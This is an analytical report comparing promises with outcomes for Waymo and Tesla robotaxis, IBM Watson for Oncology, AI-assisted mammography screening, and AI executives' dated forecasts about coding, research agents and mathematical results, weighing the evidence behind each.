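The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers that Waymo lists is by its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study by the same team, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

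Waymo has since extended the comparison to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure is corrected upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction it would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%. The data imply that Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

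In its own study, led by Eric Teoh, IIHS analyzed crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government during those years, while human drivers often reported nothing, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

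| City | Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, from a small sample |

The agreement on injuries is good evidence, since insurers pay for crashes and have little reason to favor Waymo. But IIHS used Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports, so it independently checked the analysis but not the data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the kinds of crash each company's cars have without using mileage figures, so it can't show how often they crash. The mix of crash types is still consistent with the improvements Kusano and colleagues found.

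Human drivers in these comparisons include drunk, tired and distracted people, some of them in old cars, so a careful driver in a new car is harder to beat. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its taxis still had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars. The comparison also leaves out snow, because Waymo's established cities get little of it. Another participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that a fleet might injure fewer people overall and still be worse than human drivers around emergency vehicles, or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person.

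### Tesla with and without supervisors

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. Brooks reports that the fleet began with about 30 cars and had at least seven accidents by October. That month Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but in November he spoke only of doubling it, which would bring it to about 60.

Tesla then removed supervision gradually. It tested cars with nobody inside in December 2025 and began carrying customers without a monitor in January 2026. By June it had extended unsupervised rides across the Austin area, according to HNGN's *Tesla Expands Service of Unsupervised Robotaxis To Entire Austria [sic] Metro Area* (2026). On 2 November it opened in Fort Worth, which IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) lists as the seventh city without safety monitors, after Austin, Dallas, Houston,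 Miami, Orlando and Tampa. 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026) counts eight cities in Texas, Florida and California because it includes the Californian service, which still has people at the wheel.

Tesla's unsupervised service is much smaller than Waymo's. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla said on 3 September it had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020, and a fleet of that size would have covered the additional 620,000 miles with less than a mile of driving per car.

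One million miles is also very little evidence of safety. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the same formula that gives 275 million miles for deaths, Tesla would need about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers, which it could only just have reached by September. But IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage for the study period, so outsiders could not calculate crash rates for the other companies.

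Many Tesla customers paid in advance for a car of their own that needs no supervision, and Tesla still hasn't delivered it. Its Cybercab has no steering wheel, and Tesla says private buyers may receive the first ones by the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that buyers would not be able to use the cars. If Tesla hands one over this month, a scorer should count the vehicle as delivered but not unsupervised driving.

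### A sceptic's record

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel. He has scored them every year since and plans to continue until 2050. Most of the predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he predicted that driverless taxi services would reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028, and that no motorway lane would be reserved for driverless cars before 2021. No such lane exists yet. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time, but his predictions were far closer to the truth than those of the 18 executives whose deadlines have passed.

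His clearest mistake was about San Francisco. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2032 that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service there that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He qualifies this by noting that remote staff help the cars and that Waymo sometimes drops him off away from his house. The drop-off objection fits the wording of his prediction, but the objection about remote staff is weaker because the prediction didn't mention them. Adding such a requirement afterwards can protect a sceptic's forecast, just as loosening a definition can protect a company's.

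He may also have been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that it was not on a path to becoming a real service and that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States. Ten months later Tesla had driverless cars in seven cities. His prediction covers the decade to 2036, so it could still prove right if the cars turn out to be too unsafe or too expensive to keep running.

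"No earlier than" predictions also favour a sceptic, because they are wrong only if a technology arrives early and count as correct if it never arrives. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 they were heading for less than 8%. The prediction will almost certainly hold, but Brooks himself calls it far too optimistic. A forecaster who wanted to know when to expect these technologies would also have needed a latest date.

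Brooks's prediction about 50 cities is still open. Waymo had five in January 2026, and Brooks estimated that to prove him wrong it would have to double that number during the year and then multiply it by five in 2027. Waymo has since nearly tripled the number, so it would need to multiply it by about three and a half in 2027 to reach 50.

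## IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients, to hospitals in several countries. It did so for years without showing that patients did any better as a result. It is harder for a hospital to tell whether such advice works than for a passenger to tell whether a Waymo taxi does.

### From a quiz show to cancer hospitals

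In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat the champion Ken Jennings on the American television quiz show Jeopardy!. IBM's advertisement the next day said "we are exploring ways to apply Watson skills" to health care, finance, law and academia (quoted in Lohr 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*). The word "exploring" committed the company to very little. Lohr also reports that the leading scientist behind Watson gave colleagues a warning.

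The later announcements were bolder. In March 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, announced an "outcome and evidence-based decision support system". The phrase implied that the system's advice would draw on how earlier patients had fared. They planned to have a few cancer doctors try it in late 2012 and to distribute it more widely in late 2013. Mark Kris, one of the hospital's doctors, said the approach "will profoundly enhance cancer care". In early 2013, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work* described a system that could search 1.5 million patient records, including outcomes, in seconds. Its training had started with 1,500 lung cancer cases.

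IBM was also working with MD Anderson, a University of Texas cancer hospital in Houston. In October 2013 MD Anderson (2013) announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer", beginning with leukemia. Their joint product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was separate from Watson for Oncology. A month later, MD Anderson's *The future of cancer treatment and research* said that the Oncology Expert Advisor "will soon be used by our doctors and researchers".

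Watson for Oncology went on sale in about 2014, according to a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. If sales began in autumn 2014, the slip ratio is about 1.5. By the time of the investigation, more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, only two of them in the United States. They paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

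### How the program chose a treatment

A doctor or nurse typed a patient's details into Watson for Oncology or imported them from the hospital's records. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* describes how the program returned a list of treatments within a minute, with green for recommended treatments, amber for options to consider and red for treatments to avoid. It also supplied published studies to support the recommendation.

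A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatments the program should recommend, though a user could easily assume that it had read those studies and worked out the answer itself. STAT's reporters watched three of the doctors train it on bladder cancer. One question was what to recommend when a tumour had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation specialist said that without evidence it was hard to know which treatment to recommend, but they had to choose one anyway.

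In later sessions the doctors used real cases from their hospital, but the program learned which treatments they preferred rather than which patients lived longest, so it fell short of the "outcome and evidence-based" system described in 2012. The studies it cited also did not always apply to the patient. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, sometimes saw the program recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and cite a study of patients whose cancer had.

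Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this "very unapologetic bias" by arguing that long experience is the next best thing to a randomised trial. For a rare cancer with few studies, he may well be right. But buyers needed to know whose experience they were paying for. The medical director of chest cancer care at a Florida hospital told reporters that his patients were getting "a worldwide consultation". Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health division, denied that the training made the program biased: "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

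### Why winning a quiz was weak evidence

Watson's answers were easier to check in Jeopardy! than in cancer treatment. Each Jeopardy! clue has one accepted answer, written before the game, so IBM's engineers could run Watson on thousands of old clues and count its mistakes. Because cancer specialists often disagree about the best treatment, and nobody can see how a patient would have fared on a different drug, a program can give bad advice for years without anyone being able to show that the advice is wrong.

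Quiz clues are also short and cleanly written, while medical records contain abbreviations, errors and personal shorthand. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, said that teaching a machine to read these records was much harder than anyone had expected. The right answer in medicine can also change quickly. Kris said that one conference presentation changed the treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week, whereas updating Watson meant adding new literature and new cases.

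Chin's biggest obstacle was a shortage of patients to learn from. She said that even 10,000 people with lung cancer is not a very big number. If a hospital divided them by four stages of disease, five genetic types, five treatment histories and four levels of general health, it would have 400 groups with an average of 25 patients each. If half of each group received one drug and half another, a program would be comparing about 12 people with 13, and chance could easily hide a real difference between the drugs or create a false one.

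### What MD Anderson got for $62 million

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. Over the next four years the project cost $62.1 million, according to a University of Texas audit that McCallion (2017) describes in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*. Doctors never used the project's tool, the Oncology Expert Advisor, to treat patients, and no other hospital tried it. MD Anderson had changed its medical records software without adapting the tool to it, so the tool's patient data were out of date.

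Some of the trouble came from how MD Anderson ran the project. Engadget (2017) reports that the focus moved from leukemia to lung cancer, that payments did not depend on tangible goals, and that IBM's fees were just low enough not to need the board's approval. The auditors said their findings were not an opinion on the science or on what the system could do. IBM called the project a success that "likely could have been deployed" and, according to the trade magazine MM+M, cited 90% agreement between the tool and experts. The audit is therefore good evidence that MD Anderson did not get a tool it could use, but weak evidence about the quality of the tool's advice.

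### Unsafe recommendations and the sale

Better evidence on the advice came from inside IBM. *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (STAT, July 2018) was based on slides that the deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division had presented in the summer of 2017. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found in Watson for Oncology. The slides attributed these errors largely to how Watson was trained. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the trainers had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, along with the opinions of a few specialists.

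Trainers can legitimately use invented cases to cover combinations of symptoms that few real patients have. But invented cases have no real outcomes, so they can teach a program only what its trainers would do. IBM had been telling the public that the recommendations were based on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe recommendations came from tests of the system. IBM disputed the report, and Morris's *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (2018) mentions no harm to patients.

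At the time, IBM said 230 hospitals were using the program. But more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects by 2018, MM+M reports, and IBM's health division was unprofitable despite nearly $1 billion in revenue. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022). The price was reportedly more than $1 billion, and IBM kept the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

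| Announcement | Outcome | Delivery grade |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, February 2011: exploring uses for Watson in health care | Partnership with the health insurer WellPoint that September | As stated |
| IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, March 2012: advice based on outcomes and evidence, widely distributed from late 2013 | On sale from about 2014, with advice based on specialists' preferences | In weaker form |
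| Kris, March 2012: the approach will profoundly enhance cancer care | No completed study of the effect on patients by 2017; most research measured agreement with doctors | Never delivered |
| MD Anderson, November 2013: its doctors and researchers will soon use the Oncology Expert Advisor | Shelved without being used to treat patients | Never delivered |

The third grade is the most debatable, because Kris gave no deadline and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody benefited. Watson for Oncology would count as a success if the only test were whether the product went on sale.

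### Agreement with doctors

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which the program and a hospital's doctors chose the same treatment. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* compared the program's advice with that of specialists at a Shanghai hospital for 250 patients with colorectal cancer. The program and the specialists agreed in 91% of cases, but in only 72% of those with stage II rectal cancer.

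Agreement was much lower elsewhere. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a study of 590 cases in Thailand in which agreement on past cases was 81% overall but 56% for cervical cancer. On new cases, it rose to 78% for cervical cancer and fell from 94% to 76% for rectal cancer. Swings that large suggest some of the groups were small. An unpublished Danish study found about 33% agreement, and the hospital decided not to buy the program. Across 26 studies in the review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026), agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%.

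The result also depends on what counts as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) counts a match if the program marked the doctors' choice green or amber. If the program lists one green treatment and four amber ones, choosing any of the five counts as agreement. STAT's reporters found that all but one of the studies available in 2017 came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

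The rate of agreement between doctors and the program doesn't show whether its advice was good or whether it helped. Agreement can be low for local reasons. The Danish doctors thought that the program relied too heavily on American studies, and in South Korea the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that the program most often recommended for breast cancer. Agreement can also be high when the advice doesn't help. In this invented example, doctors treating 100 patients choose the best treatment for 80 of them. Three programs then advise on the same patients, and the doctors follow the advice every time.

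| Program | Cases in which it agrees with the doctors' original choice | Patients who get the best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A copies the doctors | 100 | 80 |
| B corrects ten of their mistakes | 90 | 90 |
| C replaces ten of their good choices with worse ones | 90 | 70 |

Program A has perfect concordance and changes nothing. Programs B and C have the same concordance as each other, but B helps ten patients and C harms ten. Researchers would have to find out what happened to the patients to tell B from C.

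Watson for Oncology may have helped in places with few specialists. One hospital in Mongolia's capital had no oncologists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time. Those suggestions drew on advice from New York specialists, which could well be better than a generalist's guess. An Indian doctor valued Watson's speed, because his hospital's panel of 20 physicians could discuss only one case in six. IBM could have measured these plausible benefits.

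Andrew Norden, who had recently left his job as a deputy health chief at IBM, thought it unreasonable to demand a trial first. He said nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes because their value is obvious. But without a parachute a person falls to the ground, whereas without Watson most patients would still have had a doctor choosing their treatment. Any improvement on that doctor's choice would probably be too small to detect without a trial. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and researcher, saw a commercial reason not to run one. Hospitals were already buying the program, so a good result would have added little to sales and a poor one could have seriously damaged IBM.

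### A screening trial that counted missed cancers

AI that helps radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) has much better evidence. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to one in which software determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images and helped them spot cancers. Swedish charities and public bodies paid for the trial.

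The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that a screening missed and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates in the table come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
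| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row follows from the first two. With AI, screening found 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant.

The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. There were about 82 cases with AI-supported reading and 93 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so there may have been no real reduction. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval falls just inside that limit.

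The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial has not shown that screening with AI reduces deaths.

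An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. For 1,000 women, that would reduce 2,000 readings to about 1,120. Even if the software prevented no interval cancers, a screening service would still save that work without a measurable rise in false alarms.

The mammography software had a narrower task than Watson. It looked for one disease in one kind of image, and a biopsy or two years of follow-up would usually show whether a cancer was there. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also separates such perceptual tasks from open-ended medical reasoning, and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in two perceptual tasks, breast screening and colonoscopy. Treatment advice is harder to test, but IBM could have randomly assigned patients to doctors with and without Watson and compared survival and side effects.

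The Watson studies compared the program's choices with doctors' choices, whereas the Swedish researchers compared two groups of women and counted the cancers that each method missed. In the Swedish trial, radiologists working without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers. A program that agreed with them on every image would have had perfect concordance and missed the same cancers.

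## What AI developers said their systems would do, and what followed

IBM seldom said when Watson would improve cancer care, but the heads of today's AI companies often name the month or year by which their systems will be able to do something. Most of these forecasts concern language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. These models can answer questions, write computer code and, in recent versions, carry out long tasks as "agents" with little supervision.

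### Ten dated claims

Anyone scoring AI developers' claims has to choose them by a rule that ignores how they turned out. The table covers claims made in 2023 or later by a major AI developer or one of its leaders. Each claim had a deadline that passed by early December 2026 and describes something outsiders could at least partly check. A repeated forecast counts once. The list is still incomplete, because executives give many interviews and journalists mostly report the boldest statements.

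| Who and when | Claim | Outcome | Delivery grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | AI agents still needed human help with many research tasks in 2026 | Never delivered |
| Apple, June 2024 | A more personal Siri over the following year | Apple postponed it in March 2025 | Late at best |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), January 2025 | An AI assistant, probably Meta's, reaches over a billion people in 2025 | Meta AI had a billion monthly users by May 2025 | As stated |
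| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Llama and other open models may well become the most advanced and widely used in 2025 | Meta fell behind its rivals | Never delivered |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI about as good as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Output per engineer at Meta rose 30% | In weaker form |
| Demis Hassabis (Isomorphic Labs), January 2025 | Hopes for AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025 | Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026 | Late at best |
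| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | About half of Anthropic's code after seven months, and less elsewhere | Late at Anthropic, never delivered elsewhere |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | True of some engineers | In weaker form |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI writes most of the code in 12 to 18 months | Meta reported output per engineer instead | Not graded |
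| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI said it had one on 6 September | As stated |

Two of the nine graded claims came true on time, and in both cases the company that made the claim also measured the result. Four of the ten claims are Zuckerberg's, so the list reflects his habits as well as the industry's.

Apple and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, postponed what they had promised, so the best grade either can get is "late". Isomorphic's delay is weak evidence about its AI, because a drug also has to pass laboratory and safety tests before patients can take it.

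Zuckerberg's forecast about the assistant was fairly safe. Meta AI already had more than 700 million monthly users when he made it, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), so it needed to grow by about 43% to meet the forecast. Meta had also built it into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, where billions of people would come across it, and some of those counted as monthly users may have asked it only one question.

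On the same call he said the goal for Llama 4, the next version of Meta's freely downloadable model, was to lead the field. Goldman (2026) reports that Meta instead fell behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic during 2025. He had said only that 2025 could "very well" be the year for Llama, so a forecaster should not have treated the claim as nearly certain.

### How much code AI writes

Amodei made the best-known of these forecasts on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still decide what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure.

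He didn't say whose code he meant, and anyone scoring his claim also has to decide what counts as code. Programmers write some code for a single use, such as running one experiment, and merge other code into the shared codebase behind a company's products, usually after someone has reviewed it. Counting the single-use code raises AI's share.

Seven months after the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, checked it using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. The paper estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. With single-use scripts included, AI's share across the company was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

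Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams". News outlets reported the first, stronger statement. Redwood Research objected less to the missed date than to Amodei's failure to admit it plainly.

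Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company considers this a low estimate, because its records miss some of Claude's work and other software generates some of the remaining lines automatically. For example, if Claude wrote 80% of the lines and automatic tools generated 10%, Claude's share of the lines not generated by those tools would be 80 ÷ 90, or 89%.

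Outside Anthropic, the most regular figures come from DX, a firm that studies software developers' productivity. It asks developers how much of their code AI wrote without major human changes. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* contains the 2025 figure, and its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) contains the later ones. DX warns that developers probably report how often they hand work to AI, not how many lines it produces.

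Two other sources examined the code itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in the journal Science, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the language Python and ran it on more than 30 million updates to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counted the updates that programmers declared they had made with AI, across 5,682 important open-source projects. Many people who use AI don't declare it, so this count is a minimum.

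| Code covered | Period | Share written with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions by American programmers on GitHub | About the end of 2024 | 29% | *Who is using AI to code?* |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Merged code at 266 companies | Late 2025 | 22% | DX |
| Code at companies DX surveyed | Early 2026 | 27.4% | DX |
| Code at more than 400 companies | April to June 2026 | 51.9% | DX |
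| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| Updates to important open-source projects | July 2026 | At least 5.32% | *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* |

The Science study, published in early 2026, calls its 29% figure the current share, but the researchers' institute, Complexity Science Hub, dates it to about the end of 2024 in *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. The 29% is higher than DX's figure for a year later, probably because DX covered more programming languages and excluded code that people had heavily rewritten.

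No measure outside Anthropic came near 90%, even in mid-2026. The forecast therefore counts as "never delivered" for software in general, although DX's average nearly doubled in one quarter and could still reach 90% late. For Anthropic, "late" is a generous grade because it depends on an estimate of 90% or more by the company's leaders, which includes scripts and experimental code. Counting only merged code, Anthropic was reporting just over 80% after 14 months. Amodei had allowed six months, so the slip ratio was already 2.3.

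Redwood's author doubted Amodei's date but had still expected Anthropic to reach 90% in nine to fifteen months.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code came true first for individual programmers. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, said Claude had written every line of the 49 changes he had submitted over two days, and that an OpenAI researcher said he no longer wrote code either. A technology blogger who had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly oversimplified.

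Zuckerberg's later coding forecast is harder to judge. *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code within 12 to 18 months* (Engadget, 2025) notes that he had changed his target since January, when he talked about replacing a mid-level engineer's work in 2025. The deadline for the later forecast was October 2026. AI wrote about half of the code at DX's companies by that spring, so he may well have been right about Meta.

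### What the share of code leaves out

A high share of AI-written code doesn't mean programmers get proportionately more done, just as Watson's agreement with doctors didn't mean patients did better. AI tends to write longer code than people do. At the companies DX studied, the median size of a proposed change grew from 44 lines to 72 in a year. If AI uses three lines where a person would use one, it can write 90% of the lines while doing 75% of the work.

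Faster coding doesn't speed up the rest of a project. Suppose writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day project and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The project still takes 64 days, so the team finishes only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this problem because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, found that much of the gain from AI tools is lost before a product is finished. The tools increased the number of code updates by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. The Science study estimated that AI had raised American programmers' output by 3.6% when it was writing 29% of their Python functions, although the tools have improved greatly since.

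People inside the companies report larger gains. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks that was also somewhat too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood's guess in October 2025 was that even a 90% share would less than double an engineer's productivity.

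In January 2026 Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This forecast will be a better test because it covers the whole job, not just writing the code. It is due in January 2027.

### AI as an engineer, an intern and a genius

Zuckerberg made two predictions about AI engineers within a month. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could effectively be a mid-level engineer, according to Fortune (2025). On the earnings call, he said 2025 would be the year it became possible to build one, and that he did not expect wide use until later.

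A year later, Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) reported a 30% increase in output per engineer since the start of 2025, mostly from coding agents, and an 80% increase among the heaviest users of AI tools. An engineer who could hand work to a capable colleague at any hour should gain more than 30%, so the podcast version of the claim counts as delivered "in weaker form". The version on the earnings call could count as delivered "as stated", because a company can be able to build such an agent before many of its staff use one.

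OpenAI announced its goal of building an AI research intern in October 2025, along with a second goal, not yet due, of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at the time that the company might completely fail at this, so the announcement implied much less certainty than most. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025) quotes the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying the proposed system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

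OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building a research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI used its own metrics. The result would be more credible if OpenAI had published a test in October 2025 and let outsiders run it.

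The figures OpenAI released support a narrow reading of "intern". In mid-August its agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked, but that total includes time spent on failed runs. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents also did very little high-level planning.

There is some outside support from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for publicly available models. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had earlier told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. Brown is not a neutral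 judge, but he knows what interns do. "As stated" is reasonable as long as the reader knows that OpenAI chose the definition.

Musk made a vaguer prediction in an interview in April 2024. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports his guess that AI would be smarter than any one human "around the end of next year". *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025* (BusinessLIVE, 2024) quotes him in the same interview as saying "next year, within two years" about AI smarter than the smartest human. The most generous reading puts the deadline at April 2026.

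In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this judgement relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because finding that the model could do the job would have meant a higher risk rating. OpenAI's agents still needed human help months later, which is better evidence that Musk's date was too early. But "smarter" has no agreed test, and AI can surpass every mathematician at one problem while still needing help with routine research.

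Amodei has a similar forecast pending. In March 2025 he said that in two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any task a person can do on a computer. Because he gave a probability, "70 or 80 percent", this is one of the few forecasts by an AI executive that can be used to measure calibration. Anthropic has also given early 2027 as the date for what it calls powerful AI, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls that date unlikely.

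Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it is longer than the time he had said AI would take to reach writing 90% of code.

### Results announced as already achieved

AI companies also announce discoveries, which outsiders can check at once. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, and Weil deleted the post.

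The claim is rated "in weaker form" because finding forgotten papers is useful but is not the same as solving the problems. The solutions were correct, so exposing the mistake required checking whether they were new.

Seven months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a much better-known conjecture of Erdős's. In 1946 he had proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and the model showed that some arrangements of points exceed it. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The problem was also so famous that people would probably have noticed an earlier solution. This result is rated "as stated".

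In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. People can therefore check the proof without reading every line. They only have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. The group that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

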